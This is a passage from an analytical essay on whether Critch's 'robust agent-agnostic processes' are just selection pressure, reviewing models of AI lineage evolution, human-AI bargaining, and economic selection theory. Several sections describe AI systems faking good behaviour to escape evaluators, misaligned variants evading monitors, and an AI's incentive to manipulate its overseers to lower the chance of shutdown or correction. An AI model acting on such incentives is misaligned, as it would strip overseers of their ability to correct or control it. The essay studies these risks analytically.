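Critch and Christiano were both discussing agents that put themselves at a disadvantage by serving humans and get nothing in return. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, examine what happens if humans help such agents in return. Their model treats families of AI systems as lineages that reproduce, vary and compete. They define alignment by behaviour, so an aligned system is one that provides a service to humans at some disadvantage to itself, whatever its goals.

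Population is measured in instances, where an instance is a fixed amount of computing power that can run one copy of a reference model. Each generation is a cycle of training and deployment that lasts between three months and a year. In a normal generation, a self-directed instance funds $m$ new instances. An aligned one gives up a fraction $c$ of its resources and funds only $m(1-c)$. With probability $p$, a shock hits every instance in the lineage at once, because they share the same weights and infrastructure. The lineage can then rebuild $h_A$ instances for each one it had, and humans who choose to restore an instance add another $h_H$.

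Humans try to restore the instances that helped them. They restore an aligned instance with probability $a$ and a self-directed one with probability $1-a$, so $a$ measures how accurately they direct their support. If a fraction $f$ of a lineage's instances behave in an aligned way, its long-run growth rate is

$$p\,\log\big[(1-a)h_H + h_A + f(2a-1)h_H\big] + (1-p)\,\log\big[m(1-cf)\big].$$

The logarithms are there because growth compounds. A lineage that multiplies by 1.5 for forty generations and then by zero has nothing left. Helping humans works like fire insurance, with a premium in ordinary years and a payout after a disaster. The level of alignment that maximises long-run growth is

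$$f^* = \frac{p}{c} - \frac{1-p}{2a-1}\left(1 - a + \frac{h_A}{h_H}\right),$$

or the nearer of 0 and 1 if the formula gives a number outside that range. (This version assumes that humans are right more than half the time and offer no rewards between shocks.)

With a 2% chance of a shock and a cost of 10%, selection favours a lineage in which 20% of instances are aligned, provided humans direct their support perfectly and the lineage can't rebuild anything by itself. If humans are right 95% of the time, the figure drops to about 15%. If the lineage can also rebuild a tenth as much as humans can, it drops to about 4%. Selection favours no alignment at all if humans are right less than about 86% of the time, or if the lineage can rebuild about a fifth as much as humans can, even if humans are always right.

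When humans restore instances at random, alignment disappears no matter how much good it does. Aligned systems may make humanity richer and better able to repair computers, but the repairs then benefit every lineage, including those that never helped. Like the boat owner who stays ashore, the aligned lineage gains no competitive advantage from a benefit that everyone shares.

Humans can also pay for good behaviour in ordinary times. If aligned instances earn at least enough extra to cover the cost of the service, selection favours full alignment, even when shocks are rare. An ordinary market provides this extra pay to some extent, if customers can tell a helpful system from one that only looks helpful.

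Lo and Zhao then show how these conditions could fail. Once a lineage gets more protection by investing in its own recovery than by helping humans, selection switches abruptly from favouring help to favouring recovery. A growing AI population may also spread a fixed amount of human help too thinly. Checking which systems deserve support takes effort, and people who don't check may enjoy the same benefits. In the model, the people who check die out if the benefits are entirely public. This last result is less convincing than the others, because the model treats checking as a trait that people inherit, but a government can pay inspectors.

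Some alignment may also not be enough. Suppose AI comes to dominate human prospects, each unit of aligned activity raises human population growth by $\beta_+$, and each unit of self-directed activity lowers it by $\beta_-$. When the influence of AI has no upper limit, the aligned share must exceed

$$\frac{\beta_-}{\beta_+ + \beta_-}$$

for humans to survive alongside an AI population that can outgrow them. If the harm and the benefit are equal, this is one half, well above the 20% in the favourable case.

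### What happens when control ends

For now, humans not only give help but also decide which AI systems to deploy and copy. Lo and Zhao model this as a penalty on the growth of systems that humans judge to be self-directed. If the penalty is weak, selfishness is still an advantage. But a very strong penalty can backfire, because evaluators sometimes penalise honest systems by mistake, while systems that spend resources on faking good behaviour, or on replicating where nobody is checking, avoid the penalty altogether. In one example where evaluators are wrong 10% of the time, genuine compliance wins only if the penalty removes between about 12% and 56% of a system's growth.

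Suppose the penalty works and humans later lose the power to impose it. If they also restore systems at random and offer no other rewards, aligned systems now pay a cost for nothing. With a cost of 5% per generation and 50 AI generations in each human generation, fully aligned systems lose ground to self-directed ones by a factor of about

$$0.95^{50} \approx 0.077.$$

The arithmetic is the same as for spending out of wealth, except that the loss recurs at every training cycle instead of every doubling. If there were initially a thousand aligned systems for each self-directed one, there would be 77 for each after one human generation and about 6 after two. Self-directed systems would outnumber aligned ones before the end of the third.

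The decline can be much slower if humans continue to favour aligned systems. In three sets of simulations, the aligned share averaged at least 87% over the first human generation after control ended, although its long-run values were 48%, 20% and 38%. The share typically took 12 to 45 human generations to get close to those values. People could easily mistake the early figures for proof that alignment had lasted.

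Nobody has a record of the shocks the model describes, so the probability $p$ is a guess. Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 random combinations of parameters and found that selection produced enough alignment for human survival in only 2.4% of them. When they added a 20% reward for systems that humans chose to support, the figure rose to 36.4%. They warn against reading these figures as probabilities, because the parameter ranges were chosen for illustration. The model also assumes that instances in a lineage act independently. If they all did the same thing at once, mixing behaviours wouldn't protect the lineage, and selection would favour either complete alignment or none. The model also leaves out the companies and governments that choose which systems to copy, which are the focus of Critch's stories.

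### Bargaining with a partner that needs people less

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) presents a second model from the same month. Mutualism is a term from biology for a relationship that leaves both partners better off than they would be without each other. The paper examines how long such a relationship between humans and AI can last as AI becomes more capable.

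Humans and AI divide one unit of resources. Humans get the share $x$, which is worth $1 - e^{-kx}$ to them, where $k$ measures how productive their resources are. Before AI, humans had everything and $k$ was 1, so their payoff was about 0.63. If AI triples $k$, they need only a third of the resources to be as well off as before.

The AI population pursues its own goal with what remains. It produces $\kappa(1-x)$, where $\kappa$ is its capability, if humans get enough to keep up the work it relies on. Otherwise it produces only a fraction $\theta$ of that amount, so $\theta$ measures its independence from humans. Its payoff is

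$$(1-\alpha)\times\text{its own output} + \alpha\times\text{the human payoff},$$

where $\alpha$ is its degree of alignment. The two sides agree on the division that maximises

$$(\text{human gain})^{1-b}\times(\text{AI gain})^{b},$$

where $b$ is the AI population's bargaining power. Each gain is relative to what that side would get if the talks failed. Humans might do worse in that case than they did before AI, for example because they would lose land and energy in the struggle. They could therefore accept a peaceful bargain and still end up worse off than if AI had never existed.

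An AI population that doesn't care about humans will pay for their help, but never more than the help is worth. If humans need a third of all resources, no bargain can leave both sides better off once the AI population can produce two thirds of its output alone. (This assumes that humans can't impose costs on it in other ways.) Strong bargaining power can end the mutual benefit even sooner. After that, humans depend on being cared about. When the AI population is fully independent and has all the bargaining power, $\alpha$ must be greater than

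$$\frac{\kappa}{\kappa + 3/e}$$

if human productivity has tripled. This is about 0.90 when $\kappa$ is 10 and 0.999 when $\kappa$ is 1,000.

The required alignment approaches 1 only if more capable AI systems put an ever higher value on extra resources. Mohseni solved the model for 16,384 combinations of parameters, and no combination required an alignment of 0.9 or more when the value of the AI population's goal didn't grow with capability. The formula also treats human productivity as fixed. If human productivity rose as fast as AI capability, keeping humans would take relatively few resources, as Christiano expected, and the required alignment would never rise above some level below 1.

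The model then allows AI systems to differ from one another. Aligned variants leave humans a share $x_a$ of their resources and misaligned variants leave nothing. Monitors catch a misaligned variant with probability $q$ and remove a fraction $\sigma$ of what it has. If variants grow in proportion to what they keep, the misaligned fraction $z$ of the population changes at the rate

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = z(1-z)(x_a - \sigma q).$$

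This is the earlier equation for a changing share, applied to two kinds of agent. Misaligned variants spread when the expected penalty is smaller than the share of their resources that aligned variants give away. If that share is a third and a penalty takes half of a variant's resources, monitors have to catch more than two thirds of offenders. If aligned variants gave away only 4%, catching 8% would be enough. So if Christiano is right that looking after humans takes few resources, it should also be fairly easy to deter systems that refuse to.

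The monitors may be AI systems themselves, in which case detection gets worse as misaligned variants spread among them. If monitors would catch 80% of offenders in a fully aligned population, misaligned variants die out if they start as less than a sixth of the population and take over if they start as more.

To see the effect of speed, Mohseni follows one illustrative path on which capability rises from 1 to 1,000 and the AI population becomes steadily more independent and harder to bargain with. At the start, 80% of the AI population has an alignment of 0.99 or higher. If the mix of variants never changes, the average human payoff falls below its level before AI three quarters of the way along the path. Selection brings this forward:

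| Selection among AI variants | Point on the path where humans become worse off than before AI |
|---|---|
| None | 0.75 |
| Slow | 0.68 |
| Medium | 0.49 |
| Fast | 0.29 |

A population that never cared about humans would reach this point at 0.27. So when selection is fast, starting with an almost entirely well-aligned population gains humans hardly any time.

These points measure progress along an invented path, so they can't be turned into dates. They also depend on a pessimistic assumption that monitoring gets worse as capability rises. If monitoring quality stays constant, mutual benefit lasts longer. The most important assumption is that variants which keep more for themselves spread faster. But AI companies and their customers strongly influence which models spread, and Mohseni counts a developer retiring a model, or customers abandoning it, as a penalty. If such penalties on selfish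 systems were heavy enough, aligned systems would stay in the majority by the same equation.

### Selection has no fixed direction

Competition increases the share of whatever grows fastest, which depends on the environment. When the buyers are people, a bakery that poisons its customers soon loses to one that doesn't. When most of the buyers are automated companies, a firm may lose more by being slow than by being harmful. In Lo and Zhao's model, the same lineages compete in the same way on both sides of a threshold, but selection favours some alignment on only one side. Critch's claim that competition acts as a control loop against humans therefore needs a further premise about who pays for production.

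Whether competition removes agents that serve humans may also depend on luck. In another of Lo and Zhao's simulations, humans can restore more AI systems when there are more humans. Two runs begin with the same populations and rules. In one, five shocks hold back the AI population during the first human generation, which gives humans time to multiply. Their help becomes more valuable, and alignment rises enough for both populations to keep growing. In the other, there is only one shock. The AI population grows too quickly, humans begin to decline, and their help loses value until alignment disappears and they die out. Humans came out ahead within ten generations in 52% of 1,000 runs.

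A few accidents at the start can send such a process either way. It becomes robust only later, because the growth or decline of the human population reinforces itself. Someone who saw only the later stage of either run might conclude that competition had been bound to end that way.

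## Is it only another name for selection pressure?

A biologist would say that competition, the main control loop in Critch's account, is selection and doesn't need a new term. If companies that keep people in charge shrink and companies that replace them with machines grow, machines end up running the economy, no matter who founded the companies or what the founders wanted. Selection therefore leads to Critch's conclusion and can support the same advice.

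Critch's wording supports the objection. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, he suggests that self-copying factories are more likely in a multipolar world because of "competitive pressures selecting for agents" that produce things quickly. He also counts the race to the bottom on safety among AI companies as a RAAP, because a company that keeps its standards falls behind.

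Critch argued that it matters little who carries out the steps, and he thought this added something to earlier accounts based on market forces. But an economist had said much the same about selection 71 years earlier.

### Travellers from Chicago

Alchian's *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950) sets out to explain markets without assuming that businesspeople know how to maximise profits. In his account, firms that make profits survive, whatever their reasoning or motives, and firms that make losses disappear. Profits don't have to be as large as possible, because a mediocre firm can do well if its actual competitors are worse.

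In Alchian's main illustration, thousands of travellers leave Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road that is can predict that all the traffic will soon be on it, although no traveller planned this. If somebody moves the petrol to another road, the traffic will move too, without any traveller changing route. Alchian says that the environment has "adopted" the survivors, though they may seem to have adapted to it.

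Another of his examples is closer to the Production Web. Suppose wages rise, and every employer truthfully tells a researcher that they haven't adjusted their workforce. Firms that already used less labour per machine now have a cost advantage, so more of them survive. The average firm then uses less labour than before, and the economy becomes more automated without any firm deciding to automate.

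This gives the objector nearly everything Critch wanted from RAAPs. The result doesn't depend on what the agents know or want, and an observer can predict it without knowing the details. Alchian also warns that a long run of success can be luck, which is easy to overlook under either theory. He borrows a calculation from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins until the winner of the first toss is no longer ahead. At one toss a second for eight hours a day, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years. Similarly, if the oldest companies in some future economy were all heavily automated, we would have to find out how many other automated companies had failed before concluding that automation was why these had survived.

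### Indifferent to names, sensitive to kinds

Alchian's theory fits awkwardly with the phrase "agent-agnostic", because selection depends on differences between agents. If all companies were alike in every way that affected their growth, competition could not favour some over others.

If two of the travellers swap cars before leaving Chicago, the traffic ends up on the same road. If all of them take a road without petrol, nobody gets far. Alchian says as much when he asks for a varied set of travellers. Suppose there are 100 roads and each traveller is equally likely to take any of them. With 1,000 travellers, the chance that nobody picks the right road is

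$$0.99^{1000} \approx 0.00004.$$

With ten travellers it is about 90%. Selection gives reliable results when many agents try different things, so we should be cautious about applying it to an industry with four or five leading companies.

So a selective process is indifferent to who fills a role, but not to what they are like. Whether it is also indifferent to the starting mix of agents depends on what can arrive later. Suppose every company in an industry is careful, and each year there is a 5% chance that a ruthless one enters and outgrows the rest. The chance that at least one enters within 50 years is about 92%, so the good character of the original companies mostly buys time. A licensing rule that kept ruthless companies out would do more than any further improvement in the careful ones. (Selection may also favour the careful ones, as it does under some conditions in Lo and Zhao's model.)

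"Any company would have automated" and "only the companies that automated are left" lead to the same prediction, an automated economy, but they describe different histories. The first is about how a position affects the choices of whoever holds it. The second could be true even if half of all companies refused to automate until they closed.

### Four ways a result can outlast the agents

Selection is one of at least four ways a result can stay the same when the agents change. These ways differ in what happens to an agent unlike the others.

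| Mechanism | What happens to an unusual agent | What might stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination | It shrinks or closes | Protecting it from failure, or keeping its rivals out |
| Shared incentives | It makes the same choice for its own reasons | Changing what the choice costs or pays |
| Conformity | It becomes like the others by imitation, training or instruction | Changing the model, the training or the orders |
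| Correction | It strays and then returns, or somebody brings it back | Disabling whatever notices the gap |

Shared incentives explain the overfished lake, since anyone who buys a boat has the same reason to fish as the seller had. The aircraft carriers rely on conformity, because the Navy trains each new crew to work like the last. Alchian described conformity too. He thought that firms facing uncertainty copy whatever successful firms seem to have in common, which spreads customs such as standard mark-ups. Some firms copy badly and find something better by accident, and others then copy that.

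Shared incentives usually require agents who can see what is good for them. Gary Becker's *Irrational Behavior and Economic Theory* (1962) showed that some market results don't need even this. Becker allowed households to decide in any way at all, as long as they couldn't spend beyond their means indefinitely. Suppose a shopper has \$20 for onions and carrots and divides it at random, so that on average \$10 goes on onions. At \$2 a kilo the shopper buys 5 kilos of onions on average, and at \$4 only 2.5 kilos. Demand falls as the price rises, although the shopper pays no attention to prices. (The economists Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder later put a similar idea to the test with traders that bid at random.)

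Becker relied on elimination for producers, since a firm can't run losses forever. In *Of Microfoundations (In Memoriam Gary Becker)* (2018), the statistician Cosma Shalizi argues that budgets and bankruptcy are institutions, so if they produce the results, the economics of the market depends on its institutions and would change with them. He thinks this conclusion would have horrified Becker, who had only meant to defend ordinary economics against the complaint that people aren't rational. On Shalizi's reading, Becker ended up with a structural explanation in which the agents hardly matter.

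The argument has a limit that also applies to RAAPs. Langlois (2009), in *Irrational Behavior and Rational Addiction*, recalls the economist Israel Kirzner's reply that Becker's consumers take prices as given. Somebody still has to set the prices, so Becker had not got rid of rationality. Similarly, a process can look agnostic about its agents because we have only considered the roles in which agents make no difference.

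An article on Econlib, an economics website, uses the example of a mugger to show the other limit of Becker's argument, which is that it works only for constraints that change what people are able to do. A pedestrian who expects a mugger can still either open their wallet or keep walking, so one who chooses at random will behave the same whether or not there is a mugger. Similarly, a company that can't pay its suppliers has to stop operating, whatever its managers believe, but one that will lose customers next year unless it automates has to notice the danger and respond to it. Critch's stories contain both kinds of pressure. In version 1a of the Production Web, the auditors have no paper trail to follow, and a more diligent auditor would find just as little. But a board hands more decisions to its software because it expects to lose business otherwise, and a stubborn or inattentive board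 might not hand them over.

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz came closest to Critch's idea. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), he observed that states change their purposes and weapons, and make and break alliances, yet "similarity of outcomes prevails despite changes in the agents" (quoted in John Ruggie's *Continuity and Transformation in the World Polity*). Waltz concluded that the structure of the international system must constrain states. According to *Waltz theory of international politics*, a set of online notes on the book, he argued that structures affect outcomes indirectly, "through socialization of the actors and through competition among them".

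Waltz therefore didn't think selection alone explained the sameness. Socialisation, a form of conformity, probably matters more for states than for firms because states so rarely disappear. If a country copies its rival's army and is never invaded, the two armies have become more alike without any kind of state dying out. If Critch has only renamed an older idea, Waltz's structure is a better match than selection.

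### Where Critch's examples belong

The walk to the restaurant works by correction rather than selection, which matters because it is Critch's first example of a RAAP. A walker who wanders off comes back to the group. In a selective version, the group would still reach the restaurant, but it would leave stragglers behind, and only the people who hadn't been distracted would sit down to dinner.

Competition is an odd kind of control loop because it has no level at which the pressure stops. A thermostat turns the heater off when the room is too warm, but competition penalises a company only for being slower than its rivals, not for being faster. By using one term for the walk and the economy, Critch makes them seem more alike than they are.

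Flash War depends on shared incentives and conformity. Each country has a reason to keep threatening the other as long as the other does the same, and in version 1b the officers have public instructions to retaliate. Neither country grows at the other's expense before the war, and the war eliminates both. An objector could say that states without deterrents disappeared long ago, or that governments select officers who obey. The second point is reasonable, but it describes an employer choosing staff for a purpose, which is the kind of goal-based explanation that selection was meant to replace. Flash War lacks correction because the countries have no way to de-escalate.

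All of these mechanisms except correction are easy to find in the Production Web. Competition may eventually eliminate slow companies, managers automate because they expect this, and the software spreads from company to company. Critch's prediction is the same whether automated rivals replace the banks or the banks automate themselves, but the distinction matters a lot to the objection. One kind of bank dies out if rivals replace the banks, whereas banks that automate themselves may all survive in a changed form.

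### How much of a decline is selection?

The Price equation separates these two kinds of change. George Price first used it for genetics and then extended it to any population whose members grow at different rates. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, writes it as

$$\Delta \bar z = \operatorname{Cov}(w_i, z_i) + \operatorname{E}(w_i\,\Delta z_i).$$

Here $z_i$ is some characteristic of member $i$, $\bar z$ is its average, and $w_i$ is how fast member $i$ grows relative to the average. The covariance is the part due to selection, and it is negative if members with a high $z$ grow more slowly than the rest. The other term, which biologists call transmission, is the average change within members, weighted towards those that grow more.

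Suppose an industry has two firms of equal size, and let $z$ be the share of a firm's decisions that people control. The careful firm starts with $z = 0.8$ and stays the same size. The fast firm starts with $z = 0.4$ and grows by half. Over the same period, each firm reduces its $z$ by 0.1.

| | Careful firm | Fast firm | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control at the start | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.60 |
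| Growth factor | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| Relative growth $w$ | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1 |
| Share of the industry at the end | 40% | 60% | |
| Human control at the end | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.46 |

The last average gives each firm the weight of its final share of the industry, so it is $0.4 \times 0.7 + 0.6 \times 0.3 = 0.46$. The selection term is

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.8 + 1.2 \times 0.4}{2} - 0.60 = -0.04,$$

and the change within firms is

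$$\frac{0.8 \times (-0.1) + 1.2 \times (-0.1)}{2} = -0.10.$$

With these invented figures, human control falls by 0.14, and selection between the firms accounts for less than a third of the fall. Saying that competition weeded out the careful firm would therefore leave most of the fall unexplained.

Selection between existing firms is also limited in how far it can reduce human control. If neither firm ever changed, the fast firm would eventually take over almost the whole industry, and human control would approach 0.4. It could not fall below that, because selection can only make an existing kind of firm more common. For control to reach zero, firms have to change, or new firms with less human control have to enter. The cut of 0.1 a period would remove the last human decision-maker from the fast firm after four periods and from the careful firm after eight. The Production Web ends with humans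 having no control at all, so Critch's story needs a source of new practices as well as selection. Alchian made the general point that how common a practice becomes depends on both its chance of surviving and the chance that somebody tries it.

The equation doesn't predict anything by itself. Gardner stresses that it is an identity, true of any change. Some critics have compared it to a footballer's remark that the team will win by scoring more goals than the opposition. Gardner replies that this remark is useful to a child who is learning what football is. Similarly, the equation shows what someone has to specify when they claim that selection is at work, including which units they are comparing and which characteristic is changing.

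Critch leaves the units unclear, but his claim that competition eliminates slower "production processes (such as humans)" suggests that they are processes rather than firms. If we treat each decision as a small process that either a person or a machine controls, the human-controlled share falls from 60% to 46%, and no process changes from one kind to the other. The selection term is now −0.14, the whole of the fall, and the transmission term is zero.

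So an objector can always describe the decline as selection by choosing small enough units. But "selection" then means only that some things became more common and others less, and it no longer identifies competition as the cause. The figures would be the same if the fast firm had no competitors and its owner simply disliked having people around.

### Firms that change because they are afraid

A better reply for the objector is that the two terms have the same cause. The firms cut human control because they feared being eliminated if they didn't. Without that threat they would have left their managers in control, so the change within firms is an effect of selection pressure even though no firm has closed.

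Okasha and Otsuka, in *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change*, show why the Price equation can't settle this. To measure the effect of selection, we have to imagine that all members had grown equally while everything else stayed the same. This makes sense only if a member's growth doesn't affect how it changes. Okasha and Otsuka consider that assumption perfectly realistic in biology, since an animal with few offspring doesn't alter its genes in response. The assumption is less safe for companies, because one that is losing customers may well change its practices.

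Suppose instead that the fast firm stays at 0.4, while the careful firm, which is falling behind, cuts human control from 0.8 to 0.6. The average at the end is then $0.4 \times 0.6 + 0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.48$, a fall of 0.12. If the careful firm would have made the cut anyway, equal growth would have produced an average of 0.50, so the difference in growth lowered human control by only 0.02. If it made the cut only because it was falling behind, equal growth would have left the average at 0.60, so the difference in growth caused the whole fall of 0.12. Even perfect accounting records of both firms wouldn't let us tell these cases apart, because we would also have to know why the careful firm made the cut.

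The objection is therefore partly right. Where fear of elimination drives the change within firms, "selection pressure" is a fair name for the cause of both terms. But the phrase then covers two different mechanisms. Elimination works even if nobody foresees it, whereas fear depends on managers expecting it, and they can be wrong. A board that overestimates the speed of its rivals may replace its staff under a pressure that doesn't exist, and if other boards copy it, the whole industry may automate even though no careful firm was in danger.

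In *Functional Explanation and Virtual Selection* (1996), the philosopher Philip Pettit responds to the standard complaint that people who explain social arrangements by their useful effects have found no mechanism connecting the two. He accepts the complaint when the aim is to explain why an arrangement exists, but rejects it when the aim is to explain why the arrangement is resilient. An arrangement's resilience can be explained by a selection mechanism that would come into play if the arrangement were threatened, even if no selection actually happens. Pettit calls this virtual selection.

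For example, the founders of a delivery company might use robot managers because they love robots, without ever thinking about their competitors. After the founders retire, a new owner tries to bring back human managers, loses three large contracts to faster rivals and gives up. Competition explains why the company would probably have ended up with robot managers again whoever had bought it, but not why it had them in the first place.

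This is very close to what Critch means by robustness. Pettit (2000) makes a similar claim about theories of rational choice. He argues that to apply them outside economic behaviour, we have to accept explanations of why a pattern of behaviour is resilient. People may act out of habit or affection most of the time, and act from self-interest only if the habit starts to harm their interests too much.

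Virtual selection is narrower than a RAAP, since it leaves out the walkers, who come back because they want dinner. It also explains less than Critch wants, because it accounts for why a feature lasts, whereas the Production Web is mainly a story about how an economy run by people turns into one run by machines. Pettit's idea best fits the end of that story, when the automated companies supply one another and somebody tries to bring the managers back. It is less useful for the early years, when few companies have automated.

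Theorists also disagree about whether a functional explanation, which explains something by its effects, needs a known mechanism. The philosopher G. A. Cohen defended Marx's practice of explaining a society's economic arrangements by what they tend to bring about, such as growth in its productive powers. He thought such an explanation could be sound even if nobody knew how the effect sustained the arrangement. The social theorist Jon Elster disagreed. Natural selection supplies the mechanism in biology, but Elster thought social science seldom has an equivalent, and he urged Marxists to use game theory instead, starting from what individuals want and expect. Schwartz (1993) later argued that both had misjudged their own positions, and that Elster's insistence on mechanisms gives functional explanation a better defence than Cohen's reliance on general laws.

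Critch resembles Cohen when he says that we can predict the replacement of humans without knowing how it will happen, and Elster when he says that a robust process probably has "a control loop of some kind". An explanation on Cohen's model would need a good record of similar cases, such as industries that kept automating under many different owners. Critch doesn't offer one, so his argument depends on the control loop, and "of some kind" is too vague to have satisfied Elster. In the Production Web the loop is competition, so the explanation is again selection and the responses to it.

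### The same end state with one agent

Humans could also keep their formal authority but have no real influence in a world without competition. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) derives this outcome from a single AI system with a fixed goal.

The argument starts from the fact that people can stop or redirect the system at any time. Let $X^*$ be how well the system expects to achieve its goal if nobody ever intervenes, $v$ the probability that somebody does, and $L$ the average loss when that happens. The system can then expect to achieve

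$$X^* - vL.$$

If $X^*$ is 100, $v$ is 10% and $L$ is 30, this is 97. Reducing $v$ to 2% would raise it to 99.4. Almost any goal that takes time to achieve gives the system some reason to make intervention less likely. It could do so by attacking people, but also by behaving well, making itself indispensable or influencing those who might intervene.

Clark argues that a system whose goal is human welfare is only a partial exception. Such a system can't achieve its goal by killing the people it is supposed to benefit. But the people who can switch it off, such as operators, laboratories and regulators, are usually a tiny part of the population, so manipulating them reduces total welfare only slightly if it harms nobody else. Under Clark's simplifying assumptions, the harm deters the system only if the overseers' share of the population is at least as large as the share of the goal that manipulation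 would recover. In the example, manipulation recovers 2.4 points out of 100, so the overseers would have to make up at least 2.4% of the population, or 1.2 million people in a country of 50 million.

Clark identifies three cases where the argument fails. A system that expects its overseers to catch its mistakes has a reason to keep them effective. If living under an unaccountable power is itself a loss for everyone governed, manipulation carries a large loss no matter how few overseers there are. Manipulation may also lose the system more than it gains. Once $v$ is down to 2%, further efforts can gain it at most 0.6, so the incentive is weakest where the system has already succeeded. Clark presents the result as an incentive, not a prediction, and leaves open how often real systems hold their goals as settled in the required sense.

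This argument involves no selection, because no population of systems competes. It isn't a RAAP either, because a RAAP needs many agents. Like Critch's account, though, it doesn't depend on particular goals. The mechanism is shared incentives, but with only one role to fill. Any sufficiently capable system in that role would have the same incentive, whether it wanted paperclips or human happiness, as long as it saw no value in being corrected.

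If people someday find that their votes and board meetings no longer change anything, they won't be able to tell from that alone whether Critch or Clark was right. But the two problems have different remedies. An enforceable treaty against racing would relieve the pressure on Critch's companies, but Clark's system would still have the same reason to manage its overseers. Clark's problem would be solved if the system valued correction, though the company using it might still lose business to a faster rival.

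### When the new name is useful

Suppose a government tried to stop the decline in human control in the two-firm example by guaranteeing the careful firm enough orders to grow as fast as its rival. If fear of falling behind were the only reason for cutting human control, the guarantee would work, and "selection pressure" would be a complete and familiar explanation. Calling the decline a RAAP would add only a reminder that replacing the chief executive wouldn't help, which Alchian's readers already knew.

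But the firms might have been cutting human control because both hired the same consultants, or because their insurers told them to. The guarantee would then remove the fall of 0.04 due to selection and leave the fall of 0.10 within firms. The wider term is more useful here, because an official who thought of the decline only as selection might stop after protecting the careful firm, while one who thought of it as a result that tends to survive changes of agent would have reason to look for other causes. This matters most when several mechanisms can substitute for one another, because each can then hide the importance of the others. For example, if firms copy one another and those that resist copying fail, protecting firms from failure or campaigning against copying may seem useless when done alone.

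The wider term is also less helpful for deciding what to change. "Selection pressure" names a cause, whereas "robust agent-agnostic process" describes a result that persists as agents come and go, and the walkers, the deterring states and the automated companies fit that description for different reasons. An official who learns that a decline is a RAAP knows that dismissing one manager probably won't stop it, but still has to find out whether to protect the slow firms, change how profitable automation is or speak to the insurers.

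## What happens when the agents are replaced and the rules are kept?

In Critch's stories the ending survives every change of cast because Critch wrote it that way. An experimenter can make the same kind of change without knowing how it will turn out. The method is to keep a market's rules, put different agents into its roles and see how much the result varies, then keep the agents and vary the rules. If $Y(a, r)$ is the average result with agents $a$ under rules $r$, the two quantities to compare are

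$$\max_a Y(a,r) - \min_a Y(a,r) \quad\text{and}\quad \max_r Y(a,r) - \min_r Y(a,r).$$

A small spread across agents suggests that the process is agent-agnostic, at least for the agents tested. A much larger spread across rules suggests that structure explains more than the agents do. But both spreads depend on which agents and rules the experimenter includes. Testing five nearly identical agents under five very different sets of rules would make the rules seem to matter more, whether or not they do. The agents might also matter a lot under one set of rules and hardly at all under another, in which case there is no general answer.

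### Traders that bid at random

In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, Gode and Sunder (1993) replaced the people in a laboratory market with programs that made random offers. The idea came from a course on computer trading that Shyam Sunder taught after the stock market crash of 1987. In *The importance of structural rationality*, Sunder (2023) recalls that the students first traded by hand and then wrote programs to trade for them. The students wanted their teachers to compete too, so Sunder and Dhananjay Gode wrote a one-line strategy.

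The market was a double auction, in which buyers and sellers can post offers at any time. Only the highest bid and the lowest asking price count, and a trade takes place when they meet. Each buyer knows privately what a unit is worth to them, and each seller knows what it costs. Gode and Sunder used six buyer programs and six seller programs. In one version, every program picked prices at random from \$0 to \$200. In the other, prices were also random, but buyers never bid more than a unit was worth to them and sellers never asked for less than its cost. None of the programs had a memory or a strategy for maximizing profit. Thirteen people traded under the same auction rules.

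Gode and Sunder measured efficiency, the traders' total gains as a share of the largest gains possible. Tubaro (2009), in *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?*, gives an example in which five units are worth \$10, \$8, \$6, \$4 and \$2 to buyers and cost sellers \$9, \$7, \$5, \$3 and \$1. The largest possible gain is \$15, which the traders reach if the three buyers who value the units most trade with the three lowest-cost sellers. If the \$10 buyer trades with the \$9 seller, the \$8 buyer with the \$7 seller and so on, nobody loses money, but the total gain is only \$5 and efficiency is 33%. If the \$4 buyer takes the place of the \$6 buyer and the other traders are the same as in the best case, the gain is \$13 and efficiency is 87%.

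Duffy (2004), in *Agent-Based Models and Human Subject Experiments*, gives the average efficiencies from the experiment:

| Traders | Efficiency |
|---|---|
| Random programs with no limit | 78.3% |
| Random programs that never trade at a loss | 98.7% |
| People | 97.6% |

The constrained programs did slightly better than the people. Sunder and Gode spent months looking for a bug that would explain this. They found many, but none changed the result. They concluded that the efficiency of a double auction comes largely from its structure, regardless of the traders' motives or intelligence.

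Random offers can lead to an orderly result because the auction gives priority to the highest bid. A buyer who values a unit at \$10 picks a random bid between \$0 and \$10, while one who values it at \$4 picks one between \$0 and \$4. The first buyer usually bids more, so the people who value the good most tend to get it. Sunder estimates how much each rule adds in the worst case, using a simplified model with very many buyers who value the good too little. If a unit goes to a random buyer, efficiency can approach zero. Making offers binding and giving priority to the best price guarantees an expected efficiency of at least 75%, and letting both sides make offers raises this to 81%. If the auction stops after a single round of offers, the figure is 50%.

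### Whose rule is the budget limit?

Gode and Sunder called the limit on losses a budget constraint, and treated it as discipline that the market imposes on traders. Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, object that no market could impose it. An auctioneer can stop a buyer from bidding more money than she has, but can't stop her from paying more than the good is worth to her, because the auctioneer doesn't know what it is worth to her. On their view, the limit comes from the traders, who turn down bad deals.

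If Gjerstad and Shachat are right, the three rows of the table differ only in their agents. Replacing people with constrained programs changes efficiency by about one point, but replacing constrained programs with unconstrained ones changes it by 20. The auction is therefore close to agnostic relative to traders who avoid losses, but not relative to a class that includes traders who don't. Sunder still maintains that a rule against losses is so weak that it is almost the same as having to settle one's accounts. I think Gjerstad and Shachat's objection is stronger, because a rich buyer can make a terrible purchase and still settle her accounts.

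A company that gave up some of its profit to protect people could still stay within the limit, since the constrained programs don't try to maximize profit either, but a company that accepted losses to protect people would break it. The unconstrained programs do make losing trades, though at random and not for anybody's benefit. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether an economy of caring companies would reach the same outcome as an economy of selfish ones, which matters for Critch's claim.

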